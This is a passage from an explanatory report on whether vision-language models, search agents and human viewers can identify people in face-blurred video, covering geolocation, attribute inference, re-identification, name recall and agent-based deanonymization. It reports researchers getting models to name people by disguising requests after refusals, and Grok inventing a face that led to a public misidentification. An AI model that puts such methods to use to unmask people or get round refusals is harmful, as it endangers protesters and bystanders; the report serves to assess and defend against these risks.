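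An attacker can also connect a VLM to other tools. In *GEO-Detective* (2025), Zhang, Wu and colleagues built a system that estimates how hard a photograph is to place and then decides whether to crop it, search the web for similar pictures or both. They tested it on 1,000 Flickr photographs, with o3 as the underlying model:

| Difficulty | Right country, o3 alone | Right country, with tools | Right city, o3 alone | Right city, with tools |
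|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 74.0% | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 60.1% | 57.7% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Difficult | 35.5% | 40.1% | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Very difficult | 25.8% | 28.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% |

The tools made the system answer much more often. On difficult photographs, the share of "unknown" answers fell 23 points, from 45.8% to 22.6%, while the share with the right country rose by less than 5 points, so only about one in five of the additional answers was right. The conference version, *GEO-Detective* (2026), reports a country-level advantage of 7.2%, down from 11.1% in the preprint.

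Extra evidence sometimes misled the system. Searches for similar pictures found similar-looking places elsewhere, and a rural American house with British-style decoration could bias the models towards guessing Europe.

### Results from 2026

Newer models are much better at working out where a picture was taken. Jin and colleagues gave four VLMs 500 pictures from Cityscapes, a public collection of dashcam images, covering 18 European cities. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2% of them within half a kilometre of the right location and 74.4% within 10 kilometres. GPT-5.2 placed 11.4% within half a kilometre, Gemini 2.5 Flash 15.8%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, 41.6%. Blurring all the text the researchers' detector found lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's half-kilometre score only to 37.6%, so signs and shop names were not its main source of information.

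Some of this may be memory, since Cityscapes has been public for years and its pictures may have been in the models' training data. *Where or Who?* (2026), which tests the more recent GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, raises the same concern about a set of geotagged Flickr photographs. It also reports that the ranking of location systems can change because of "photographer leakage", where pictures by the same photographer appear in both the training and test data. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their own photographs, but only in California.

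How well models compare with people also depends on which people they are tested against. In *GeoAgent* (2026), where models can move around in the scene, Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right city 50.1% of the time, with a median error of 5 kilometres. The human reference figures were 7.1% and 996 kilometres. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) tests 23 systems in real Street View scenes, and the best one did worse than an expert. Many of the failures happened because systems declined to answer or ran out of steps, which a more persistent system could avoid.

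None of these studies repeats the 508-video test with 2026 models. Tömekçe and colleagues found that the models with the best general image understanding were also the best at inferring attributes, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do. It is unclear how far the improvement in inferring location carries over to occupation or income, because people in many different jobs own the same laptop and sofa, which makes these objects weaker evidence of occupation than a street corner is of location.

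### Shrinking the set of possible people

An inferred fact helps to identify someone by ruling other people out. If N people could be in the clip, and a share p₁ of them have the first attribute, p₂ the second and so on, then the number left after k independent attributes is

N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each added attribute also raises the chance of excluding the right person, because any inference may be wrong. If the inferences are right with probabilities r₁ to rₖ and their errors are independent, the chance that the right person is still in the set is r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ. With three attributes at 70% each, that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the attacker rules out the person in the clip about two times in three.

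Suppose the woman in the heron jacket lives in a town of 100,000 people and each inferred attribute fits one resident in ten.

| Attributes used | People left | Chance she is among them, each 70% reliable | Chance she is among them, each 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 70% | 95% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 49% | 90% |
| 3 | 100 | 34% | 86% |
| 4 | 10 | 24% | 81% |
| 5 | 1 | 17% | 77% |

In the video study, accuracy was below 70% for most attributes. When Qwen-VL-Max was given whole videos and produced an answer, it was right 79% of the time on gender, 50% on age and 35% on occupation. Multiplying these figures gives a 14% chance that all three are right.

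A careful attacker would keep residents who match at least two of the three attributes, rather than requiring all three. This would leave about 2,800 people instead of 100, but raise the chance that the woman is among them from 34% to 78%. The attacker could then rank the 2,800 by how well they fit and look for further evidence.

Attributes and errors are rarely independent, which can help or hinder the attacker. Most nurses are women, so "woman" rules out few people once the attacker has inferred "nurse". Errors can also share a cause. If a visitor borrows a staff fleece, a model may get her occupation, income and education wrong. With three inferences that are each 70% accurate, the right person would stay in the candidate set 70% of the time if the errors always coincided, but only 10% of the time if they never did.

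Luo and colleagues measure how far a location guess narrows the search in bits, where each bit halves the area left. Without the factor of 100 by which they multiply their scores, the formula is

bits = H + V × log₂(A ÷ (π × median error × mean error))

V is the share of photographs the model answered, A is the Earth's land area, and H depends only on V and is never more than 1. For GPT-5, with a median error of 4.35 km and a mean of 11.26 km, the second part is 0.784 × 19.9 = 15.6. Adding 0.75 for H gives 16.3 bits, compared with 13.1 for the humans. The difference of 3.2 bits corresponds to an area about nine times smaller. But narrowing the location from the whole Earth to California accounts for about 8.5 bits, and somebody watching a local news programme already knows the region.

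A location also narrows the set of people only if the attacker knows how the person is connected to it. An attacker who locates a photograph taken in someone's kitchen can find that person's address, but someone photographed at a march could be anyone who was in town that day.

*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes a system that combines details from several images of one person, and reports that this makes its inferences more accurate. If the heron jacket links footage of the march to footage from the railway station, the attacker can add the platform the woman used and the time of her train to what the placard shows. If the link is mistaken, the attacker would attribute a stranger's details to her.

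Readable text can shorten the list much faster than any of these guesses. If one frame shows the name of the ward on the woman's lanyard, the attacker can narrow the list from 100,000 residents to 20 staff, with little risk of wrongly excluding her. An attacker who doesn't know the staff would still need their names and photographs, and a way to compare the photographs with the clip, such as another VLM.

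## Vision-language models that match or name people

A VLM could help an attacker name someone in a clip in three ways. It can judge whether the clip shows the same person as a picture already labelled with a name. It can recall a name it learned in training, as when a model recognises a president. Or it can search the web for clues from the footage until it finds a name that fits. Blurring the face hinders some of these methods much more than others.

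### Judging a shortlist

An attacker with captioned photographs of the 20 ward staff could ask a VLM to compare the clip with each one. For a large gallery, the VLM needs another system to pick the candidates first. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) tested this arrangement on CHIRLA, a dataset of 22 people filmed by seven cameras in an office over seven months. The people changed clothes between sessions.

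Two specialist clothes-changing models, SapiensID and DIFFER, rank the gallery separately. If their top pictures carry the same person's label, the system keeps SapiensID's ranking. In the other 60% of searches, it merges the top of both lists into a pool of up to 16 pictures, which Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose VLM, then ranks. None of the three models was tuned on CHIRLA. The table gives Rank-1 for each scenario.

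| Scenario | DIFFER | SapiensID | Both specialists' scores combined | With the VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, person reappears | 54.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| Same session, several cameras | 52.7% | 61.3% | 64.5% | 76.1% |
| Different days, several cameras | 42.6% | 43.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| Different days (long-term) | 30.9% | 35.5% | 41.0% | 46.9% |
| Average | 45.1% | 51.4% | 55.0% | 64.4% |

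The VLM raised average Rank-1 accuracy by 13 points over the better specialist. The true gain is uncertain with only 22 people, but the researchers estimate it at between 9 and 17 points. In the long-term scenario, the system was still wrong more than half the time.

VLMs need a lot of computation, which is one reason to use them only on a shortlist. A specialist model converts each gallery picture into an embedding once, and comparing embeddings takes very little computation. A VLM has to process the query and the candidates together, and repeat this for every search. Even with these short lists, the VLM used more than 99% of the system's computation. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues consider it infeasible to run one over a large gallery.

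Long lists also make the VLM less reliable. Enlarging the pool from 16 pictures to 40 gave it more chances to find the right person but did not improve Rank-1. When it ordered 40 pictures from SapiensID's list alone, 32% of its long-term answers were not valid orderings and had to be corrected.

When the specialists disagreed, the pool of 16 contained the right person about 91% of the time, so using a short list excludes few correct matches. The VLM can compare these candidates for distinguishing features, whereas a specialist model converts each picture to numbers separately. The published rates imply that SapiensID's first choice was right in about 35% of the disputed searches and the VLM's in about 56%.

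Swapping the order in which the VLM received the two specialists' candidates changed its first choice in 18% to 31% of the disputed searches, although average accuracy barely changed. In one failure, it treated long hair as a sign that someone was a woman and ranked the correct pictures lower.

### How much the face contributed

Faces were visible throughout this test. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues chose CHIRLA partly because its pictures are sharp enough to show faces, and they did not repeat the test with faces hidden. The 13-point gain is therefore evidence about how VLMs judge unredacted pictures, and some or most of it might disappear after blurring.

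Vision-language models can match faces. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) tested 41 models on face comparison and other tasks. Without tuning, the best model correctly matched 96.77% of same-person pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of news photographs, at a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of pairs showing different people. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, found that such models still trail specialist face recognisers when the user can tolerate very few false matches. That weakness matters much less when comparing a face with a short list of ward staff than when searching a whole city.

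A VLM's developers or users can also train it to match people. Li and Gong (2026), in *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification*, showed a model pairs of pictures that a specialist found hard to tell apart and trained it to answer "Yes" if they showed the same person and "No" otherwise. To compare two new pictures, they use the model's raw scores for the two words to calculate a distance:

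distance = e^(no/τ) ÷ (e^(yes/τ) + e^(no/τ))

Here τ controls how sharply the distance responds to a difference between the scores. With τ = 1, a score of 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" gives a distance of 0.12, and swapping the scores gives 0.88. The system combines this distance with the specialist's own and applies it only to the nearest candidates. Li and Gong report consistent gains on pictures from datasets the model had not trained on.

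Li and Gong instruct the model to consider the face, age, hair, build, clothing and bags, and to disregard the background and pose. Most of these cues remain visible when only the face is blurred, so an attacker might do well by training the same kind of model on blurred pictures, though Li and Gong did not test this.

Some benchmarks make matching look easier than it is. *Find Them All* (2025) includes sketches, drone images and partly hidden people, but the model only has to choose between four gallery pictures for each query. One of them is always correct, so random guessing would score 25%.

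### Recognising the person behind the camera

Footage from head-mounted cameras can be used to test recognition with the target's face out of shot. Xue, Baid and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models*, gave VLMs earlier clips from one wearer's camera and asked whether a new clip came from the same wearer. The available clues included the wearer's hands, their phone, how they swiped its screen and the people they spent time with. The researchers were studying assistants for smart glasses, which need to identify whose history they are using.

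Putting the earlier clips straight into the prompt hardly helped. The researchers then had each model build a set of notes on the wearer's appearance, possessions and behaviour, with a frame or short clip attached to each note as evidence. As the model processed more footage, it added, confirmed, revised or withdrew notes. For each new clip, it read the notes and retrieved the evidence for only the relevant ones.

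| Model | New clip only | With all earlier clips | With notes and selected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.8% | 51.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.1% | 55.4% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.5% | 55.7% | 72.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 55.3% with the written notes alone, compared with 50% for random guessing, so it needed the pictures to recognise details such as a particular pair of hands. It scored 67.9% when given the evidence for every note, which was lower than when it chose what to look at.

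An accuracy of 72.8% would be of limited use in a search. If the model were as likely to make a false match as to miss a true one, it would wrongly match about five of 19 other people. Even so, the result shows that a general-purpose VLM can link clips to some extent without the person's face. Other people's faces may have helped, because the clues include a wearer's friends and housemates, and blurring those faces would make the task harder.

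*EgoPrivacy* (2025) reports that foundation models can infer a camera wearer's demographics from first-person video without tuning, and can identify the wearer after training on labelled footage. A protester who posts chest-camera video with every bystander's face blurred may therefore be less protected than the bystanders.

Models did much better when they could see the person they had to recognise. In another of Xue and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash was 88.0% accurate at deciding whether someone in a clip matched a set of reference pictures, where chance was again 50%. The footage came from six people who lived together, so the model had few people to tell apart.

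### Names recalled from training

A model may have seen thousands of captioned photographs of a celebrity during training. *Multi-modal Identity Extraction* (Webster and Furon, 2025) measured how many names an attacker could recover from what a model had memorised, using only photographs. It mainly tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Many VLMs process images with CLIP or something similar, though CLIP itself does not write answers as a VLM does.

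They took photographs of about 8,000 public figures from a dataset called VGGFace2 and compared each one with captions of the form "A photo of" followed by a name. The list of names combined those 8,000 with roughly a million living people who have pages on English Wikipedia. For each person, the attack counts how often each name comes top across the available photographs. It accepts the leading name only if it wins clearly:

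votes for the leading name ÷ votes for the runner-up > threshold

Suppose an attacker has ten photographs of one person. If the model predicts one name for eight of them and the next most common name for one, the ratio of the two counts is 8. If the counts are four and three, the ratio is 1.3, which is below the threshold, so the attack gives no name. Raising the threshold leaves more people unnamed but makes the names the attack does give more reliable.

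An attack on the most vulnerable CLIP model recovered 32.5% of the names with at most one error in 200. It used every available photograph, several hundred per person on average. With ten photographs per person, it recovered 18.7%.

Webster and Furon also gave four VLMs a single photograph of each of 4,000 people and asked for about ten possible names. GPT-4o's answers included the right name for 52.5% of people, Gemini 1.5 Pro's for 33.5%, Qwen2-72B's for 22.8% and Pixtral-12B's for 8.4%. The models also invented names for people they did not recognise. After the researchers used CLIP to filter the answers until 95% of the accepted names were right, the share of people GPT-4o correctly named fell to 22.3%.

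Recall also varies between newer models. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested InternVL3.5-14B on four photographs each of several celebrities. The model named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time and Cristiano Ronaldo once. It never recognised Lionel Messi and twice called him Cristiano Ronaldo.

### The closest test with blurred faces

Webster and Furon repeated the CLIP attack on altered versions of the photographs. The originals show the head and a little of its surroundings. The researchers cropped one set tightly to the face and heavily blurred the face in another. The table gives the share of people the attack named when 95% of the accepted names were right.

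| CLIP model | Original photographs | Face only | Face blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14, trained on ordinary web pictures | 44.8% | 25.9% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L-14, trained with faces blurred | 36.3% | 2.1% | 0.25% |

Blurring almost eliminated recall, so hair and the outline of the head were not enough for these models to name people reliably. But the photographs showed very little clothing and scenery, which make up most of what remains in redacted video. A footballer's shirt and number, or a politician's official lectern, might still help a model name the person correctly. Recall could identify only people whose names and pictures appeared together in the training data, though, and the woman in the heron jacket probably isn't one of them.

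In the second row, the developers of the DataComp dataset had blurred faces before training to protect the people in the pictures, but the model still learned many of their names. The model performed poorly on tightly cropped faces, so Webster and Furon suggest that it relied on both the face and its surroundings. They conclude that the blurring was probably too weak.

### Rules against naming people, and refusals

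Developers try to stop their products from using this knowledge. Webster and Furon quote Anthropic's 2024 usage policy, under which, if an image contains a human face, "Claude never identifies or names any humans in the image". They report that OpenAI also prohibits identifying people, and that Google's reverse image search usually limits its results for searches with a face. Anthropic's wording does not clearly cover people whose faces have been blurred.

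In Webster and Furon's tests, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Pixtral-12B refused direct requests to name the person in a picture. The researchers got names by disguising the purpose of the request. The 52.5% for GPT-4o therefore measures the model's ability to identify people, and an ordinary user who asked directly would have learned much less.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPriv*, measured refusals more systematically. They invented 40 people and made ten images for each, including faces and documents with details such as addresses or travel plans. They asked more than 50 VLMs to connect this information, for instance by deciding whether two images were about the same person or by using a location to link a face to an identity. Because the people were invented, the models could not recall them or look them up, so this tests linking within the supplied material.

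| Model | Refused | Right, all questions | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 46% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| QvQ-72B | 9% | 63% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 83% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 87% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 0% | 84% | 85% |

GPT-5 had the lowest score in this group because it often refused to answer. When it did answer, it was as accurate as any other model in the group. It may have refused harder questions more often, which would make the last column slightly overstate its accuracy, but refusals clearly lowered its overall score more than any lack of ability did.

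Refusals were also inconsistent. GPT-5 refused 30% of the questions at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 68% at its highest. At the medium setting, it refused 43% of questions in English and 56% in Chinese, but at the lowest setting it refused more often in English. Across all the models, the refusal rate for questions about re-identification was only 7.9%.

These figures describe 2025 models answering questions about invented people, and a developer can change what a model refuses with any update. They are weak evidence of how often a newer model would refuse to name a real person in a news clip, but they do show why an editor should not count on refusals. Anyone can download Qwen3-VL or Llama 4 and run it without a company monitoring its use. The VLM that judged the CHIRLA shortlists was also a downloadable Qwen model, which the researchers ran on two graphics cards.

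### Agents that search for a name

An agent, a model that can use tools such as web search and choose its own next steps, could name someone it had never seen in training. The best measurements of this come from text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web for the person who matched the summary.

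The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It gave a wrong name for 25 and no name for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues say the same work might take a human investigator hours.

The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier targets than most, because people who link to their own LinkedIn profile are not trying hard to stay anonymous. A more realistic test used interviews that the AI company Anthropic had conducted with scientists and partly redacted before publishing. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to name nine correctly and two wrongly, based on the researchers' own checks. Lermen and colleagues report that an earlier attack on the same interviews, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), named six of 24.

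The interviews resemble face-blurred video in that the publisher had removed only some of the identifying details. The agents could match the remaining description of someone's research to published papers. Similarly, a hospital ward's name on a placard in a video could be matched to a staff list if the hospital publishes one online.

Lermen and colleagues also built a system for matching people across large databases. It uses a shortlist, much as the CHIRLA system does. A model extracts facts from each profile, an embedding search picks the nearest candidates, and a reasoning model compares them closely. With 99% of proposed matches correct, the embedding search alone found 4.4% of the true matches between Hacker News accounts and LinkedIn profiles. Adding the reasoning step raised that to 45.1%.

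How well this would work from video is unknown. A forum user may have posted for years about employers, projects and places, whereas ten seconds of the march show a placard, a lanyard, a banner and a jacket. Some of those clues may also be wrong, since people carry other people's placards. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) treats agents that work out where photographs were taken and agents that identify the people behind accounts from their text as parts of the same threat, but cites separate studies of each.

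Clearview AI, which sells face-recognition searches to police, has been testing its own agent, a prototype called InquiryIQ. The agent takes the result of a face search and looks online for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social-media accounts and associates, according to a WIRED report relayed in September 2026 by Gulf News in *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, also describes InquiryIQ as an extension of a face search. Clearview told WIRED that it had not released the tool to police and that a person would have to verify its findings.

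InquiryIQ starts from a face match, so it could not use a properly blurred face. It could use a bystander's clear photograph of the woman in the same jacket, and then gather in minutes what an investigator once had to look up site by site. If the face match or the link between the pictures was wrong, it could also build a convincing profile of the wrong person.

### The missing test on blurred video

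No published study appears to have measured how often a current VLM correctly names people in video with blurred faces. Webster and Furon tested naming with blurred faces, but they used CLIP and still photographs of heads. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave VLMs real videos, but left the faces visible and asked for attributes rather than names. *Generative Video Anonymization* evaluated redacted video with specialist recognisers of appearance, faces and gait, which only match clips of the same person and do not name them. Lermen and colleagues measured the whole process of naming people, but used text rather than video.

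The results of such a test would depend heavily on who was in the videos and what the model could use. Without a search tool or reference pictures, a VLM could hardly name a private person even with her face in full view, so a low score would not show whether the blur worked. With a search tool, one readable name badge could be enough to identify her. Public figures would fall somewhere in between, because a model might recognise the setting as well as the face.

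The model might also give a wrong name. The VLMs in Webster and Furon's tests invented names even when the face was clear, and blurring gives them less information. A viewer who asks a chatbot about a blurred protester and gets a confident wrong answer may pass on the name of someone who was never at the march.

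## Human viewers and reported cases

Most people who see the blurred protester on the news will just watch, without running a search or asking a chatbot, and a few of them will already know her. Psychologists were testing what such viewers can recognise long before vision-language models existed.

### Famous people on television

Lander, Bruce and Hill (2001), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity*, asked people to identify celebrities in short television clips, with faces pixelated in one experiment and blurred in the other. Viewers could still name some of the celebrities, and they did better with moving clips than with stills. Demanet, Dhont and colleagues (2007) report in *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* that viewers in the pixelation experiment named 65% on average. The figure was 55% with 10 blocks across the face and 78% with 20.

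The clips showed at least the head and shoulders, so haircuts and glasses may have helped viewers recognise people. Demanet and colleagues tested this with still pictures of 90 celebrities and 90 unknown people, each shown for three seconds. They pixelated the face alone, the face and hair, or the whole person down to the chest, with 8, 14 or 20 blocks across the face.

When only the face was pixelated, the 36 viewers named at least 45% of the celebrities they knew, even with the coarsest blocks. Guessing explains little of this, since across all the treatments they named only 7.8% of the unknown people. With 8 blocks, pixelating the hair as well made people harder to recognise, and pixelating the shoulders and clothes made them harder still. With 20 blocks, pixelating more than the face made no difference, presumably because viewers could still recognise the face.

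Celebrities are an unusual test, because viewers have seen so many pictures of their faces. Demanet and colleagues suggest that clothing may be a better clue to people the viewer knows personally. They also point out that journalists often judge by eye whether they have hidden someone well enough, but rarely know the person, so they can't tell what a relative would notice.

### Strangers with a short list

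In *Effectiveness and Users' Experience of Face Blurring as a Privacy Protection* (2017), Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues tested viewers who had never met the people in the pictures. Each of 47 participants saw two group photographs taken on a university campus, one with a blurred face and one without. An arrow marked one person, and the participant chose between "None of the above" and three identity photographs of people with similar height, hairstyle and skin colour.

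| | Face visible | Face blurred |
|---|---|---|
| All answers right | 74% | 49% |
| Right when the person was among the three | 76% | 69% |
| Right when the person was not among the three | 69% | 24% |

When the right photograph was there, blurring lowered the score by only 7 points, which could be chance. It did far more harm when the right photograph was missing, where it seems to have led many viewers to pick the wrong person when they should have picked nobody. The percentages imply that about 21 participants saw a blurred face in this situation and about 16 of them picked somebody. Their confidence averaged around 4 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with more than 5 for people who answered correctly. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few participants.

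Li and colleagues' experiment shows how much a short list of candidates helps viewers identify someone in a blurred photograph. Every person in the photographs was a stranger to the participants, so the experiment did not test the paper's conclusion that blurring does not protect people from viewers who know them. However, someone who knows the person shown can supply a short list of candidates from memory.

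### Matching bodies

In the campus photographs, people could compare a blurred figure with a clear face. *Can we recognize people based on their body-alone* (Simhi and Yovel, 2020) used a task closer to linking two clips. Participants watched a video of a person walking towards the camera, then saw a second recording, made up to six months before or after, and said whether it showed the same person. The researchers made the task harder by pairing people of the same sex who looked roughly alike. Each row below comes from a different group of 15 participants.

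| What the second recording showed | Said "same" when it was the same person | Said "same" when it was someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Video with the head blurred | 78% | 33% |
| Video with the head covered | 75% | 34% |
| Four stills with the head covered | 71% | 45% |
| One still with a computer-generated head | 59% | 44% |
| One still with the head removed | 58% | 52% |
| One still of the face alone | 79% | 24% |

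Participants did clearly better with moving bodies than with stills from the same videos, mostly because they made fewer false matches. They did no better than chance with a single headless still. Adding a generic head helped slightly, although they all knew it was the same head each time. Simhi and Yovel think that seeing a head on a body prompts the brain to process the body as a whole person.

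Strangers matched people almost as well from a moving body with a blurred head as from a still face. On a measure that also uses their confidence, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79 with the body and 0.85 with the face. But a stranger this accurate who compared the protester with the 20 staff on her ward would wrongly accept about six of the other 19 as her.

Rice, Phillips and colleagues (2013), in *Unaware Person Recognition From the Body When Face Identification Fails*, used face-recognition software to select pictures in which the face was almost useless for identification. Viewers did little better than chance when they saw only the face, but were as accurate with the face removed as with the whole person visible. According to Simhi and Yovel, the edited pictures kept the hair and the outline of the face, which makes them similar to images in which only the face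 is redacted.

Participants in that study said they had relied heavily on facial features, but their eye movements indicated that they had not. A viewer who recognises someone in a blurred clip may therefore be wrong about which detail revealed the person's identity, so an editor who asks a few colleagues what they noticed could cover the wrong detail.

### Colleagues and friends

*Person De-Identification in Videos* (Agrawal and Narayanan, 2011) provides the clearest evidence that familiarity matters. The researchers filmed students at their institute in Hyderabad and obscured the whole body, which hides much more than redacting only the face. Two of their treatments blurred the figure, and two smeared its colours along curved lines to distort the outline. Viewers then tried to pick the person from a set of clear photographs.

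The table pools the results for those four treatments. The strangers were visitors to a technical event. They could also watch clear videos of the candidates in other clothes before giving a final answer.

| Viewers | Photographs to choose from | Right | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 20 | 9 of 35 (26%) | 5% |
| Students from other laboratories, who knew the people slightly | 30 | 49 of 120 (41%) | 3% |
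| Students from the same laboratory | 30 | 92 of 120 (77%) | 3% |

Doubling the reach of the blur barely reduced recognition by close colleagues, who identified people correctly 24 times out of 30 with the weaker blur and 21 times with the stronger one. Viewers said that a person's walk was a big give-away. They recognised one person with a very unusual walk about 80% of the time, but another with no distinctive walk or build only about 20% of the time. Because of this variation, the average recognition rate is a poor guide to how safe any one person would be.

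Earlier experiments isolated the way people walk by filming them in the dark with small lights on their joints. *Something in the way they move* (2025), a review of research on movement and identity, describes a 1977 experiment in which viewers correctly identified which of six friends was walking in 38% of cases, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The review also reports that seeing familiar faces move helped viewers less when researchers slowed down, sped up or reversed the clips, which suggests that viewers learn the timing of a person's movements as well as their appearance.

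An older study suggests that friends cannot always do this. *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (Burton, Wilson and colleagues, 1999) used footage from a cheap security camera at the entrance to a university psychology department. Students whom the filmed lecturers had taught recognised them very well, but students from other departments and police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service did poorly.

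The researchers then edited three-second clips and asked 25 students who knew the lecturers to name them. Covering the body with a black rectangle, or replacing the motion with seven stills, made only a small difference to accuracy. Covering the head made the students extremely inaccurate, although the body, clothes and walk were still visible. Burton and colleagues conclude that the students had mainly recognised the lecturers by their faces, even in such poor pictures.

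Several differences could explain why these students did much worse than the Hyderabad colleagues. The students had to name the person without photographs to choose from. They knew the lecturers from classes, where they would seldom have watched them walk, while members of a laboratory see each other move around every day. The black rectangle also hid the hair and head shape, whereas a heavy blur over the whole body may leave traces of both. Face-only redaction usually leaves the hair visible, so the Glasgow result probably overstates how well it would stop students from recognising someone who teaches them.

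Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, explain how friends recognise each other in shared photographs. They say hairstyle, clothing and build suggest a likely person, and the rough shape and colouring of the face then confirm the guess without the viewer examining the features closely. The event, the caption or whoever posted the picture also helps friends work out who was likely to be there. Wang and colleagues base this explanation on earlier research and what they call "life experience", and did not test it in a new experiment. Their claim that friends can accurately recognise people they know very well when no face is visible is stronger than Burton and colleagues' results support.

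The researchers were designing a tool that alters a face enough to defeat face-recognition software while friends can still recognise the person. If it works as intended, people could use it for holiday photographs, but a broadcaster could not use it to hide a source from her family.

A viewer's expectations can matter more than their skill at recognising people. Suppose a viewer who is no better at matching bodies than Simhi and Yovel's strangers thinks that the woman on screen is Anna. If she could equally be any of 1,000 women at the march, including Anna, the chance that the viewer is right is about 0.2%. The chance rises to 70% if the viewer is a colleague who already thought there was an even chance that the woman was Anna, because Anna had talked about going. A colleague would usually also be better than a stranger at recognising her.

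This is why it is hardest to hide a person's identity from acquaintances. Editing the video cannot remove what they already know about the person, and acquaintances such as an employer or a former partner often have the most reason to care.

### The wrong man in Minnesota

In January 2026, a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota. To identify the agent, social-media users used Grok, X's AI model, to remove the mask from a picture. The resulting face spread widely and led people to misidentify the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. This account comes from Cooper and Farid (2026), who cite a report by the US broadcaster NPR and an article by Grove denying that he was the agent.

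The agent was wearing a mask, and nobody had blurred the picture. The picture did not show the features under the mask, so the ones Grok generated were invented. The case is therefore not evidence that anyone can reverse a blur, but it does show how readily people will treat a generated face as a photograph and attach a name to it.

Cooper and Farid then tested how well AI tools can remove masks. They gave ChatGPT and Gemini photographs of 91 US senators in medical masks and asked them to generate the hidden part of each face. They then used a face recogniser to compare the results with the senators' official portraits.

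The recogniser failed to match 8.1% of the generated faces with the right senator when its threshold was set to wrongly match one in 100 pairs of different people, and 52.3% when it was set to wrongly match one in a million. The tools' results also varied from one attempt to the next. When the researchers had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, the similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Two real photographs of the same person average about 0.71.

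They conclude that the technique is not suitable for identifying people. But nearly half the faces still matched at the strictest threshold, which is not very reassuring for someone relying on a mask. The senators' fame may have raised that rate, because their portraits were probably in the models' training data. The eyes and forehead also came from the real photographs, and the study does not report how often the recogniser would have matched the masked photographs without help from AI. It also does not measure how often a generated face resembles an uninvolved person, as happened in Minnesota.

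Cooper and Farid mention a similar problem from 2025. After the killing of the US activist Charlie Kirk, a widely shared picture of the suspect turned out to be an AI-enhanced version of a grainy surveillance image, with facial features that were almost entirely made up.

### Cases and rates

Obscured pictures have also led to correct identifications. anlen and Ivens (2026), in *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, relate a case they heard from Farid, an expert in detecting manipulated images. Nearly 20 years ago, a serious criminal posted photographs of himself online with his face twisted into a spiral. Someone reversed the effect with Photoshop, the program that had created it, and the identification led to his arrest. A spiral only moves pixels, so it is much easier to undo than a blur. anlen and Ivens also report that people have used free refocusing software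 to identify Tinder users who had "liked" their profiles, but do not say how often the identifications were correct.

All these cases concern the face. Confirming that a jacket, a tattoo, a voice or a street identified someone takes more evidence. A court, regulator or news organisation would have to establish that the name was right, that the viewer had worked it out from the redacted footage without a tip-off or an unredacted copy, and which detail was responsible. The viewer's own explanation may not settle that last point, given how wrong Rice and colleagues' participants were about what they had looked at. A search history or a matching photograph would be better evidence.

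A single well-documented case can prove that a method has worked at least once and reveal a danger missed in laboratory studies. Participants in Li and colleagues' study picked the wrong photograph in private, but social-media users accused Grove in front of a large audience.

Reported cases cannot show how often viewers identify people in blurred video, because nobody knows how many blurred clips broadcasters and campaigners have published or how many viewers have tried to identify the people in them. Ten confirmed identifications would be a rate of one in 100 if there were 1,000 such clips, but one in a million if there were ten million.

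The count of identifications is also unreliable. A manager who recognises a nurse in footage of a march may never mention it, and the nurse may never learn why her contract was not renewed. Failed attempts to identify someone are even less likely to be recorded. Misidentifications are more likely to become known when the person accused can respond publicly, as a newspaper publisher can.

### Changes in filming practice

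In 2024, Human Rights Watch changed how it films people who need anonymity for their safety, according to Ivens, its head of open source research, and anlen, who works on AI at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. Its teams used to rely on darkness, blurring or other effects, but now try to avoid recording anything identifiable. They film the person facing away from the camera, behind an object or only as a shadow, and keep landmarks and other recognisable features out of the shot.

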